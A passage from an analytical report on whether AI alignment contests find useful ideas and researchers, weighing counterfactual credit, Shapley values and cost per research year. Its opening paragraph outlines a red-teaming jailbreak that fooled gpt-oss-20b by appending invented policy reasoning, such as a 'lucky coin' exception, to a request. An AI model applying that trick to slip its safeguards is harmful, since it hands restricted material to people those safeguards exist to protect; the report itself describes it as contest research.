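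OpenAI's 2025 contest to find flaws in its freely downloadable model gpt-oss-20b drew over 600 submissions. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a symposium where fifteen prize-winning and commended teams presented their work. Durner's favourite project got past the model's safeguards by adding invented reasoning about its rules to the user's request. For example, an attacker might add that anybody with a lucky coin could receive restricted information. The researchers found that the model's internal activity resembled what they saw when the model reasoned about policy itself. The attack also worked on another OpenAI model.

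The gpt-oss contest also shows that a winner is not necessarily a recruit. Holistic AI (2025) announced that its joint team with University College London was one of ten winners and had won $50,000. Holistic AI is an established company that sells AI governance, and OpenAI could have found it without a contest. The contest may still have alerted OpenAI to individuals on the team.

Another OpenAI contest in 2026 had an explicit recruiting aim, although its subject was not alignment. Parameter Golf asked entrants to build the best language model that fit within 16 megabytes. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that OpenAI might interview top performers and planned to hire a small group of junior researchers. More than 1,000 people took part. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* later called the contest a "meaningful talent discovery surface" but named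 no one the company had hired.

OpenAI could check every record-breaking entry by running it, but still had trouble deciding who deserved credit. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI coding agents, and many submissions made only small changes to the leading ones.

Gray Swan has continued to advertise for people. In October 2026, it announced on its *Latest News* page a $300,000 challenge to find the "next generation" of red-teamers. The challenge is too recent for there to be a record of who was found through it.

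### Why a list of successful winners proves little

Someone who favours contests as a way to find people could cite impressive examples from these cases, including Turner at Google DeepMind, Jacob Hilton at ARC and Samuel Marks. Durner describes Marks as a safety researcher at Anthropic, and he is presumably the Sam Marks who won $20,000 in the first round of the ELK contest.

We should expect such a list even if contests do nothing for anyone's career. Fourteen people won money from the AI Alignment Prize. Suppose each had a 30% chance of an alignment career whatever happened in the contest, which is cautious, since many of them already had one. Then about four would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be

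1 − 0.7¹⁴ ≈ 99%.

Anyone who searched the list for success stories would almost certainly find one, and would naturally tell it. Turner's case has this problem too, because he stands out among the fourteen only in hindsight.

Counting all the winners would help, but the losers need counting too. If 30% of the losers also went on to alignment careers, the judges' choices didn't predict who would. If only 10% did, the judges may have recognised ability, the prize may have helped the winners get jobs, or the winners may have started with more experience. Comparing winners with people who narrowly missed a prize, as Agarwal and Gaule did with Olympiad medals, would separate these explanations better.

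Such a comparison needs more people than any one of these contests can provide. A researcher would need about 90 winners and 90 near-winners to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% at the usual significance level. The ELK contest awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Several organisers would have to pool their records, but their contests differ so much that the combined result might be hard to interpret.

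The records are also hard to get. After the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, a reader commenting on Mowshowitz and colleagues' announcement asked for links to all the entries. One of the organisers refused, saying that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Kosoy likewise decided in advance not to publish ALTER's scores. Unsuccessful entrants may be grateful for this, but organisers could protect them and still report how many entrants had found alignment work two years later.

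Training programmes show that it is possible to report results for a whole group, including people who published nothing. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship for safety researchers since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. These figures don't show what the fellows would have done otherwise, and a high rate is not surprising because Anthropic chose them and paid them to do research.

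Successes can also go unrecorded. A company might have hired the fortieth-place entrant without mentioning the contest, and searching for the winners' names would not turn up that hire. In the table below, "unknown" means there is no good public evidence either way.

| Contest | Stated purpose | Entries | Money awarded | Ideas later used | Winners later hired or funded | Newcomers among winners |
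|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | More and better alignment work | Over 40, 37, 12 and 10 | $60,000 | Yes, including Garrabrant's taxonomy and Turner's second idea | Turner, but link to prize unproven; several already in the field | Turner; others unknown |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Find tasks on which larger models do worse | 99 | $55,000 | Yes, in further experiments | Unknown | Unknown |
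| ELK contest, 2022 | Solve ELK and help people understand it | 197 | $274,000 | Little sign of it | Hilton and probably Marks, but link to contest unproven | Not Hilton; others mostly unknown |
| ALTER prize, 2022–2023 | Advance one research agenda and hire people for it | 1 | None of the $50,000 | No winning idea | No winner | No winner |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | Novel work on two problems; raise awareness | 118 | $61,000, plus honourable mentions | Thornley's, largely by him; Perez's, but not because of the contest | Unknown for most; some already in the field | Not Thornley or Perez's team; others unknown |
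| OpenAI Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | Find unfamiliar risks and candidates for a team | Hundreds | $250,000 in credits | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI contest, 2025 | Find ways to break AI agents; interviews for the top ten | Unknown, from thousands of people | $171,800 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI gpt-oss contest, 2025 | Find flaws in one model | Over 600 | $50,000 to one of ten winning teams; others unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not Holistic AI; others unknown |

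## What would have happened without the contest

Alexander Turner won $10,000 from the AI Alignment Prize and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. How much credit the prize deserves depends on what he would be doing now if nobody had run it. People who evaluate charities and policies call that alternative the counterfactual. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gives the usual measure of impact as the value of the world with an agent minus its value without that agent.

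For contests it helps to turn this into a fraction. The counterfactual share of a result is the part of its value that would not have come about without the contest:

share = (value with the contest − value without it) / value of the result.

The value of a contest's result is, for an idea, all the benefit the field gets from it while it remains useful and, for a hire, the work she does in her new job. The value without the contest includes whatever would have replaced that result, such as someone else's version of the idea or the work the hire would have done in another job.

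### Never, later or anyway

Suppose a contest produces a test that detects when AI systems are hiding their goals. The test is equally useful every month for five years, until a better one replaces it.

- If nobody would ever have thought of it otherwise, the counterfactual share is 100%.
- If another group would have published it a year later, the contest added one year out of five, and the share is 20%.
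- If the entrant was about to post it on a forum anyway, the share is zero.

The organiser will rarely know which of these is true, but she can put odds on them. If she thinks the chances are 20%, 50% and 30%, the expected share is

0.2 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 0% = 30%.

The middle case is sensitive to timing. If half of the test's value comes in its first year, perhaps because companies use it on systems they are about to release, a year's delay would lose that half, and the expected share would rise to 45%.

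The same calculation applies to a hire. If a researcher stays in a post for five years, and the team would otherwise have hired her six months later in its next hiring round, the contest accounts for 10% of her work there.

### Why ideas and hires need different questions

Whether an idea would have appeared without the contest depends mostly on who had it. An established researcher has a salary and a list of things she means to write, so she may well have published her winning entry anyway, which was the complaint about some awards in the AI Alignment Prize. A newcomer is less likely to have written hers anyway, though somebody else might have had the same idea. In the ELK contest, 16 of the 29 entries that ARC listed by name used one basic strategy, so ARC would still have received that strategy if any one of those entrants had stayed out. A large share of a contest's ideas could therefore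 depend on the contest even if few depend on any single entry.

When a contest leads to a hire, its effect is harder to judge if the person is a newcomer, who may be able and determined enough that an employer would soon have found them anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) cites a survey in which 30% of alumni of the MATS training programme said they would have taken part without a stipend, and argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached alignment research anyway. Nearly all contest entrants have shown the same motivation, since they work for weeks with no promise of pay.

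Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth in the field only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the role. She cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. If that is roughly right, an employer filling a junior role will often have a runner-up who is nearly as good as the person hired, and a contest that supplied the hire has added only the difference between the two.

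A hire who leaves another safety team probably adds less to the field than her new employer thinks. Suppose her work is worth 8 units a year at her old team and 10 at the new one. If neither team can find anyone else, the field gains 2 units a year, so 20% of her new work is due to the contest. Now suppose the new team would otherwise have hired a newcomer worth 7. If her old team hires him instead, the field still gains 2, because the two of them produce 17 units instead of 15. If her old team leaves the post empty and he goes into another field, the total falls from 15 to 10, and the contest has done harm. Jacob Hilton, who had done related research at OpenAI before he joined ARC, may be an example of a hire from another safety team.

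A published idea doesn't leave a gap in the same way, although its author might have spent the time on something better.

### Dalrymple and Viteri

Results often have several causes. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the ELK contest, it gave David Dalrymple a retroactive $5,000 for a proposal he had already made, so the contest played no part in producing that idea. But Dalrymple had read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and he wrote under ARC's list of first-round winners that he would have been about half as likely to come up with the idea without it. He had therefore suggested passing 25% of his prize, or $1,250, to Viteri, and he believed ARC had done so.

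Viteri's share is 25%, even though his comment doubled Dalrymple's chances of finding the idea, because the shares have to add up to one prize. If each share were instead the percentage by which the chance of finding the idea would fall without that person's contribution, Viteri would get 50% and Dalrymple 100%, and ARC would have to pay out one and a half prizes.

Dalrymple used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves. It imagines the members joining one at a time, credits each with what he adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Write v for the value each group would produce, and set the value of the idea to 1. Dalrymple alone produces 0.5, Viteri alone produces 0 and the two together produce 1. If Viteri joins first he adds nothing, and if he joins second he raises the total from 0.5 to 1. His share is

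½ × [v(Viteri) − 0] + ½ × [v(both) − v(Dalrymple)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

Dalrymple adds 0.5 if he joins first and 1 if he joins second, an average of 0.75. According to the EA Forum's *Shapley values*, the rule is attractive because the shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal credit, and the result doesn't depend on who actually came first.

The split depends on the estimates used to calculate it. Setting Viteri's solo value to zero assumes that he would never have had the idea alone, but he was capable enough to win $10,000 for a proposal of his own. If he had a 10% chance of getting there alone, his share rises to 30%. The split also depends on who counts as a member of the group. Nobody could have proposed a strategy for ELK in response to ARC's report if ARC had not written it. If ARC is counted as a third member, without which the others achieve nothing,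 Viteri's share drops to one sixth, and ARC and Dalrymple get five twelfths each. This doesn't make Dalrymple's suggestion unreasonable, since ARC was very unlikely to award part of the prize to itself.

### A contest, a course and an interview

The same method can divide the credit for a hire among three causes. *Shapley values an introductory example* applies it to three players in a card game. Suppose a student takes an alignment course, does well in a contest and then impresses an employer at interview. Suppose also that the hire has a value of 1 and that the employer never hires anyone without an interview. The interview alone is worth 0.2, meaning that she would have had a fifth of the chance of being hired with only the interview. The interview and the contest together are worth 0.5, and the interview and the course together are worth 0.4.

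| Order of joining | Contest adds | Course adds | Interview adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, course, interview | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contest, interview, course | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Course, contest, interview | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Course, interview, contest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Interview, contest, course | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Interview, course, contest | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.25** | **0.20** | **0.55** |

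The contest gets a quarter of the credit, but its counterfactual share is 60%, because the chance of a hire would have been 0.4 without it. The counterfactual shares of the course and the interview are 50% and 100%. A donor who supported all three and added up the counterfactual shares would believe she had paid for 2.1 hires when there was one.

Sempere favours the Shapley value for situations like this, with an enthusiasm he calls "on the verge of partisanship". It prevents the double counting, but a sponsor deciding whether to run the contest again should use the 60% if she knows the course and the interviews will go ahead either way, because that is what she would lose by stopping. The Shapley value also doesn't account for how much time or money each contribution took. Here more than half of the credit goes to an interview that may have taken two hours.

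### Asking winners and employers

The easiest way to estimate a counterfactual share is to ask the winners what they would have done without the contest. Training programmes already ask their participants a similar question. MATS reported that, of the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme, 24% might have spent the time on independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% might have worked at a technology company on something else. Participants could choose more than one answer.

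MATS has also surveyed its alumni about their publications. In a reply to Thomas-Walters's post, Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. He also reported that 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers match the "never" and "later" cases quite well, but "possibly" and "probably" imply very different probabilities. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, the programme was essential to between 16% and 62% of the publications, depending on how many people chose each word. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, according to Thomas-Walters.

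People are also poor at judging what a prize did for them. The economist David McKenzie, who has no connection to the Inverse Scaling Prize, was able to compare such judgments with measured effects. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, McKenzie (2017) studied a business plan competition in Nigeria that assigned $34 million in grants at random, about $50,000 to each winner. He followed the applicants for five years, and later asked winners what would have happened if they had lost and losers what would have happened if they had won. *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2018) reports that winners overestimated how much the money had helped their firms survive and grow. Losers estimated fairly accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but greatly overestimated how much it would have helped the firm grow. The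 answers also didn't show which kinds of people had gained most.

Alignment researchers may be better at this than business owners, but they are guessing about the same kind of thing. Dalrymple's "about half as likely" is also a guess, and if he had said 80% as likely, Viteri's share would have been 10%.

Employers can describe the alternatives to hiring a contest winner, which the winner can't. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make the appointment, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. An organiser could also ask whether the manager had heard of the candidate before the contest. This takes a few minutes, and the manager has less reason than a prizewinner to flatter the organiser.

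### Narrow winners and narrow losers

A stronger method is a regression discontinuity design, which Agarwal and Gaule used on Olympiad medals. It compares people who only just won with people who only just lost. If judges' scores are noisy, chance largely decides who wins near the cutoff, so the two groups should be similar in ability, and later differences between them are probably effects of winning.

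Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied it to Dutch grants of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. The programme had a hard cut-off, so every winner scored higher than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared applicants in the two places just above the cut-off with those in the two places just below it.

| Outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
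|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original award. But publications and citations did not jump at the funding cutoff. Winning seems to have helped people get money and posts without making their research measurably more productive. If an alignment contest worked this way, its winners would build impressive funding records mostly because the contest had endorsed them.

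Part of the gap came from losers who stopped applying, which fits Turner's guess that many people gave up on the AI Alignment Prize after seeing who won. Because the losers were in the contest too, the comparison measures the effect of winning rather than of holding the contest. The gap makes the contest look better than it was if losing discouraged them, and it leaves out anything they learned from entering.

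The Dutch figures may also be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the analysis with six funders in Europe and North America. It again found that early winners did better later, but close to the funding cutoff the gap was only two percentage points (20% against 18%).

Thomas-Walters wants AI safety training programmes to make this comparison. She examined 17 of them and found that none had published results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. One commenter, who works for the training programme ML4Good, objected that his programme exists mainly for its best three participants, and that studying people near the cut-off reveals little about them. In reply to a similar objection, she said that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

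Both points apply to contests, but the objection is weaker for contests if entries predict ability as loosely as the earlier correlation of 0.3 implies. The best future researcher may then easily be close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters cites supporting evidence from a senior researcher who rated 60 junior ones. The two who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

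### Following every entrant

An organiser who follows up all her entrants, including the losers, also has to trace those who left the field. Earlier research on grants found that narrow losers who applied again were later cited more than narrow winners, as if rejection had improved them. The six-funder study suggests instead that mostly the strongest losers apply again. Losing entrants who still post about alignment after two years are probably also stronger than most losers, so comparing only them with the winners would make winning look less useful than it was.

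Even complete records can't show what would have happened if nobody had held the contest. Random assignment gets closer, as it did in Nigeria. An organiser with thirty borderline entrants could draw lots to decide which fifteen to introduce to employers. Any later difference in jobs between the two groups would then be due to the introductions or to chance. Some entrants would find this unfair, but a lottery announced beforehand seems no worse than an arbitrary ranking.

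Chance is the larger problem, because even the ELK contest is too small for a reliable comparison. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Suppose these went to 56 different people, and that 12 of the prize winners (37.5%) and 6 of the people with honourable mentions (25%) later had alignment jobs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +37 percentage points, so winning a full prize could account for none of the winners' alignment jobs or for nearly all of them.

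## Judging cost-effectiveness under each view

A sponsor deciding whether to pay for another contest will rarely know what share of the last one's results would have happened anyway. She can still add up what it cost, estimate a range for what it produced, and check which assumptions would change her decision.

### What a contest costs

Prize money is the easiest cost to find because organisers announce it. Judging also takes expert time, and LessWrong lists the demands on organisers' time and a lack of prestige as the two bottlenecks for the AI Alignment Prize. Entrants spend time too, and most win nothing.

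The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave out $274,000 in the ELK contest. It is unclear how long the judging took, but ARC wrote that it was short of time and did not plan to correct any mistakes. If ARC spent two hours on each of the 197 proposals, judging took 394 hours, or about a tenth of a year's work for its two researchers. ARC's hiring post for early 2022 offered salaries of $150,000 to $400,000. At the midpoint of $275,000 for a 2,000-hour year, the judging would have cost about $54,000.

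Several people reported how long they spent, or expected to spend, on ELK. Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total, and said much of it felt like leisure. A co-author of ARC's report, who did not work at ARC, guessed that someone like her starting from the finished report would need about 20 hours for an even chance of winning $5,000. A software engineer whose jobs were unrelated to machine learning also planned to spend about 20 hours. Experienced people were faster, and one needed about five hours to absorb the report and another hour to produce a proposal.

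So 20 hours per proposal seems like a reasonable assumption, which gives a total of 3,940 hours, or about two working years. The total would be one year at 10 hours per proposal and three at 30. Twenty hours is too high for people who submitted several proposals, since they had to read the report only once, but the total leaves out everyone who tried the problem and submitted nothing.

ARC's awards averaged about $70 for each hour that entrants put in, which would be decent pay if everyone had received it. But if each of the 56 awards went to a different proposal, entrants spent 2,820 unpaid hours on the other 141.

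A funder's cost is the prizes plus judging. The cost to everyone involved is judging plus the value of entrants' time. This second total leaves out the prizes because they are money changing hands and pay for some of that time, so adding them would count part of it twice. For ELK, the two totals are about $328,000 and $251,000 if entrants' time is valued at $50 an hour. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their experts, the second total rises to about $645,000.

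Very low cost figures usually leave out some expenses. Apart Research runs hackathons, short events at which participants produce a piece of research. By November 2025 it had held 45, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports. A local hub in Bogotá for one of these hackathons cost about $3,430, or $310 per finished report, compared with almost $1,400 per proposal for ELK's prizes alone. But the Bogotá organisers worked unpaid, and Apart covered the prizes, judging and online platform centrally. AI Safety México reports spending about $35 per attendee on a three-day hackathon at two sites, but the venues were free and the budget went mainly on food and logistics. These figures can't be compared directly with ELK's, which covers prizes.

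### A formula for each view

For someone who wants ideas, the value of a contest is

idea value = usable ideas × worth of each × counterfactual share.

For someone who wants people, it is

talent value = people placed × years each works × quality × counterfactual share.

The ideas and people a contest finds can both be valued in research years. A year from a researcher of ordinary ability doing work of ordinary relevance counts as one, and a year from someone twice as productive counts as two. An idea is worth the research time it saves, or the time the field would have been willing to spend to get it. For example, an idea that saves ten people six months each on a doomed approach is worth five research years. Dividing the contest's cost by its value in research years gives a cost per research year.

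Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong estimate when the factors are related. Suppose a contest places two people. One has a quality of 2 and a counterfactual share of 0.1, because an employer would soon have found her anyway. The other has a quality of 0.5 and a share of 0.9. For each year they both work, the contest adds 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 research years. Using the average quality of 1.25 and the average share of 0.5 would give 2 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, nearly twice as much. Organisers should therefore calculate each person's contribution separately and add them up, especially since the best entrants often needed the contest least.

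Hires also cost money after the contest ends. A hire's salary counts as a cost of the contest only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, since an employer who would have filled it anyway would pay the same salary without the contest.

The two values can be added as long as nothing is counted in both. The simplest rule is to divide them at the contest's closing date. Whatever was in the entries by then counts as ideas, and whatever the entrants do later, in jobs they got through the contest, counts as talent. For example, Elliott Thornley wrote a winning entry on the shutdown problem and did much of the later work on it himself. If a contest had led to his being hired for that work, an organiser who counted all the research that followed from the idea as part of its value, and then counted his research again as talent, would have counted the same papers twice.

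An organiser can divide a contest's whole cost by the number of ideas or by the number of hires, but she can't present both results as if she had paid for the ideas and the hires separately. She should add the value of the ideas to the value of the hires, then divide the total by the cost.

### The price of a hire from ELK

Suppose the ELK contest led to one hire. On prize money alone, the cost of that hire is $274,000 divided by the counterfactual share.

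| Costs included | Total | Cost per hire if share is 0.5 | Cost per hire if share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $274,000 | $548,000 | $2.74 million |
| Prizes and judging | $328,000 | $656,000 | $3.28 million |
| Judging and entrants' time at $50 an hour | $251,000 | $502,000 | $2.51 million |

The choice of costs affects the result much less than the counterfactual share does. At the midpoint of ARC's salary range, $548,000 is about two years' pay and $2.74 million is about ten. Spending ten years' pay to find one person is very hard to defend. Two years' pay is also a lot, but an organisation with two researchers might spend it to find an excellent third who stayed a long time.

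No public evidence shows that the contest led ARC to Jacob Hilton, the obvious candidate for a hire it produced, so crediting it with 0.5 of a hire is generous. If it is credited with 0.3, the prize money comes to about $913,000 per hire.

ARC also had a cheaper way to learn about applicants, since its ordinary hiring process included a paid one-day work sample. If ARC paid for that day at the midpoint of its salary range, each work sample cost $1,100, and the prize money would have covered about 250 of them. Supervising that many would have left ARC's staff little time for other work, and some entrants would never have applied for a job. Still, watching someone work on ARC's own problems for a day is probably at least as informative as reading a proposal.

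A research fellowship is another alternative with published costs. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For winter 2027, it offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, which could total about $62,000 over 12 weeks, excluding housing and other support.

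MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. If a fellow costs $60,000 in total, which is a guess, each placement costs $75,000. With a counterfactual share of 50%, each additional placement costs $150,000, a little over a quarter of the ELK figure. If the contest's counterfactual share is also 50%, the fellowship's would have to drop to about 14% for the two to cost the same.

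The comparison is rough, though. The 80% figure comes from MATS itself and includes people who would have worked in the field anyway. Most of the fellowship's money pays for training, so the fellowship would be a poor deal for an employer who only needs to find someone already able to do the work. One researcher as accomplished as Hilton may be worth several average placements. If ELK led to four hires with the same share, its cost per hire would fall below the fellowship's.

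### The idea that would justify the same money

The break-even point depends only on the prize money and the counterfactual share, so the arithmetic is the same for an idea as for a person. If the contest produced one usable idea with a counterfactual share of 0.5, that idea had to be worth $548,000, or about two years of an ARC researcher's time, for the contest to break even. With a share of 0.1, it had to be worth about ten years.

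Two research years is not an absurd standard, since an idea that saved eight people three months each would meet it. But ARC's prices suggest that the contest fell well short. ARC offered at most $50,000 for a proposal, and at that price it would have taken about eleven ideas with a share of 0.5 to match the prize money. ARC awarded no prizes of that size. An idea can be worth more than its buyer pays, though ARC set the top prize before it knew what it would receive and had good reason to make it attractive.

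The other possible source of value is the public list of failed strategies. If the list saved 100 researchers a week each, or two working years in total, it was worth $275,000 at ARC's midpoint salary and a share of 0.5, almost exactly the prize money. But probably fewer than 100 people would otherwise have spent a week on those strategies after the contest, and ARC itself moved on to a different approach. If the number was ten, the list was worth about $27,500.

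The ELK contest therefore looks like a poor way to buy ideas, based on the public evidence. It might have been a reasonable way to find people, but only if it made a large difference to at least one good hire.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The most detailed published estimate for a contest of this kind is in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). The paper describes models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, commissioned to compare ways of getting more safety research done. One of the programmes was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A trojan is hidden behaviour, planted in an AI system, that only a particular input triggers. Entrants tried to detect trojans designed to be hard to find.

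CAIS measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of 40-hour weeks, with two weeks off, that meets six further conditions:

- a research scientist does the work;
- her ability is average for machine-learning researchers;
- her topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model;
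- she is at her most productive;
- she does the work now;
- she stays in the AI profession.

CAIS adjusted other work up or down. It counted an hour from a professor as worth ten from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or doctoral student as worth a tenth of one. For each participant, the total over a career is

QARYs = e × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) s(t) dt.

Here e is the weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. The other terms can change over time: h is the amount of research, r its relevance, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d the discount for later work, and s the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

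In a simple example from the analysis, a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers, each of whom would otherwise spend 60 years on irrelevant topics. It gives each researcher a 1% chance of spending those years on adversarial robustness instead. Ignoring discounts and retirement from the field, the programme produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per researcher, or 60 in total. That is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

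### The Trojan Detection Challenge estimate

The challenge had a budget of $65,000, including $50,000 for prizes. At the model's cost of about $300 per participant, that budget implies a little over 200 people. CAIS considered trojan research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumed that scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already had a 50% chance of working on trojans, and that their other work was a tenth as relevant as adversarial robustness. The average relevance of their work before the contest was therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05 times that of adversarial robustness.

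CAIS then assumed that 2% of these people's research would shift towards trojans after the contest, raising the average to 5.15. That average matches a shift of 2% of their other work. If 2% of all their research had shifted, the average would have risen to about 5.25, and the lasting benefit would have been twice as large. Engineers, who made up much of the field, did not change what they worked on.

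Using the 1% shift from the simple example, CAIS estimated that the challenge produced 120 QARYs. Weighting people by type cut the estimate to 45, and using the relevance figures above raised it to 360. It fell to 26 once CAIS allowed for productivity, for people leaving AI, and for when the research happens. It counted research a year from now as worth 20% less than research today.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
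|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Imagined prize on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Funding one scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding one doctoral student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, the challenge was more than twice as cost-effective as paying a scientist, but much less cost-effective than the social event. CAIS assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, so one year of her work comes to 100 QARYs before discounts and 84 after. The social event was so cost-effective because it reached several hundred people for about $15 each, and CAIS assumed that many of them would change their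 research slightly. One reader who examined the code calculated that this came to about half a research year per attendee, and found it surprising.

The estimates depend most on relevance. The imagined prize is a version of the challenge with a smaller prize fund and a different subject, AI systems that avoid seeking power, which CAIS considered 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Together, these changes made it 25 times as cost-effective as the challenge. CAIS acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could produce results more than a thousand times apart. It got most of its inputs from practitioners "following a short moment of thought", and described them as first-pass guesses. It recommended that future assessments compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

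The model also measures neither the ideas nor the people a contest finds. The challenge's organisers reported that entrants had greatly improved on strong existing methods for detecting trojans, but a better detector adds nothing to the QARY total unless it changes what people work on. CAIS also set every participant's ability to the average, so the estimate includes no value from identifying unusually able people. Nearly all of the contest's estimated value came from steering researchers towards a particular subject. A contest entered only by professors would score very well, even if it discovered no one new.

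QARYs can measure the value of a hire if ability is allowed to vary. Suppose ELK led to one hire who stays for five years, with a counterfactual share of 0.5. At CAIS's discount rate, five years are worth about three. If the researcher has average ability and a topic as relevant as trojans, the contest produced 3 × 10 × 0.5 = 15 QARYs, or about 55 per $1 million of prize money. If her ability is ten times the average, as CAIS assumed for its funded scientist, the figure is 550, which is higher than the challenge's. Adding five years of salary at ARC's midpoint to the cost would cut 550 to about 90. The result depends heavily on the researcher's ability, which a contest for finding people is supposed to reveal.

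### A later estimate

Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for an alignment contest since. The closest is about careers. In 2026 a first-year university student posted *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, which estimates what one more early-career researcher contributes. He or she assumed that a new researcher produces 0.3 times the field's average output for two years and 0.7 times for the next two. Over 3.6 working years, the time left before the assumed arrival of human-level AI, this comes to

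2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7

quality-adjusted years. With an assumed counterfactual share of 30%, the researcher adds about half a year.

If ELK had placed one such newcomer, its prizes would have cost about $530,000 for each quality-adjusted year. But the post is a weak source. Its author drafted it with the help of an AI model, later admitted attributing forecasts to a group that had not made them, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The 30% was a guess. Still, newcomers take time to become productive, so a sponsor who expects AI to advance quickly should put less value on finding beginners.

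A commenter on the post raised the concern that some safety research may do harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. This problem affects every formula here. A contest that finds a very productive person for that kind of work has negative value, even if it identified that person accurately.

### Two contests whose ranking reverses

Two hypothetical contests each cost $200,000. The first is for new tests of AI systems and attracts mostly established teams. In the second, students attempt an unsolved problem, and an employer is ready to hire.

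| | Tests contest | Student contest |
|---|---|---|
| Usable ideas | 4 | 1 |
| Worth of each idea in research years | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual share of ideas | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Idea value** | **1.5** | **0.2** |
| People placed | 1 | 3 |
| Years each person works | 4 | 4 |
| Quality | 1 | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual share of hires | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Talent value** | **0.4** | **2.9** |

A sponsor who wants ideas would pay about $133,000 per research year through the tests contest and $1 million through the student contest, so she would renew the tests contest and close the student contest. A sponsor who wants people would pay $500,000 through the tests contest and about $69,000 through the student contest, so she would do the opposite, even if she agreed with the first sponsor on every number in the table.

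The student contest comes out ahead when the two values are added, by 3.1 research years to 1.9. The tests contest would come out ahead if each of the four tests were worth more than about 1.3 research years instead of 0.75. That higher value will seem reasonable to someone who thinks a single good test can redirect a whole field, but too high to someone who has watched many tests go unused.

A sponsor who cares only about AI safety should normally want the highest total value from ideas and people combined. The choice of view still matters, because both values depend on what the organisers do. The student contest may place no one, and so have no talent value, if nobody has a vacancy or a grant ready, and the four tests may be worth nothing unless someone publishes and maintains them. An organiser can realistically do only some of this follow-up, so she has to decide in advance which value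 to pursue.

### Claiming success afterwards

Talent discovery is a convenient excuse for a contest that found no ideas, and an organiser who can't name a good hire can still point to what entrants learned or to the publicity. Suppose a contest has a 20% chance of appearing to succeed by luck on each of four independent measures. The chance that it appears to succeed on at least one is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

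This is a fair objection to many claims about contests, but it doesn't show that contests never find people. An organiser who expected only ideas but found an excellent colleague has still gained something. But outsiders can't tell how many other unexpected results she would have been equally happy to report. ARC at least announced in advance that it aimed to hire, but it didn't say how many hires would count as a success, so nobody can say that it missed its target.

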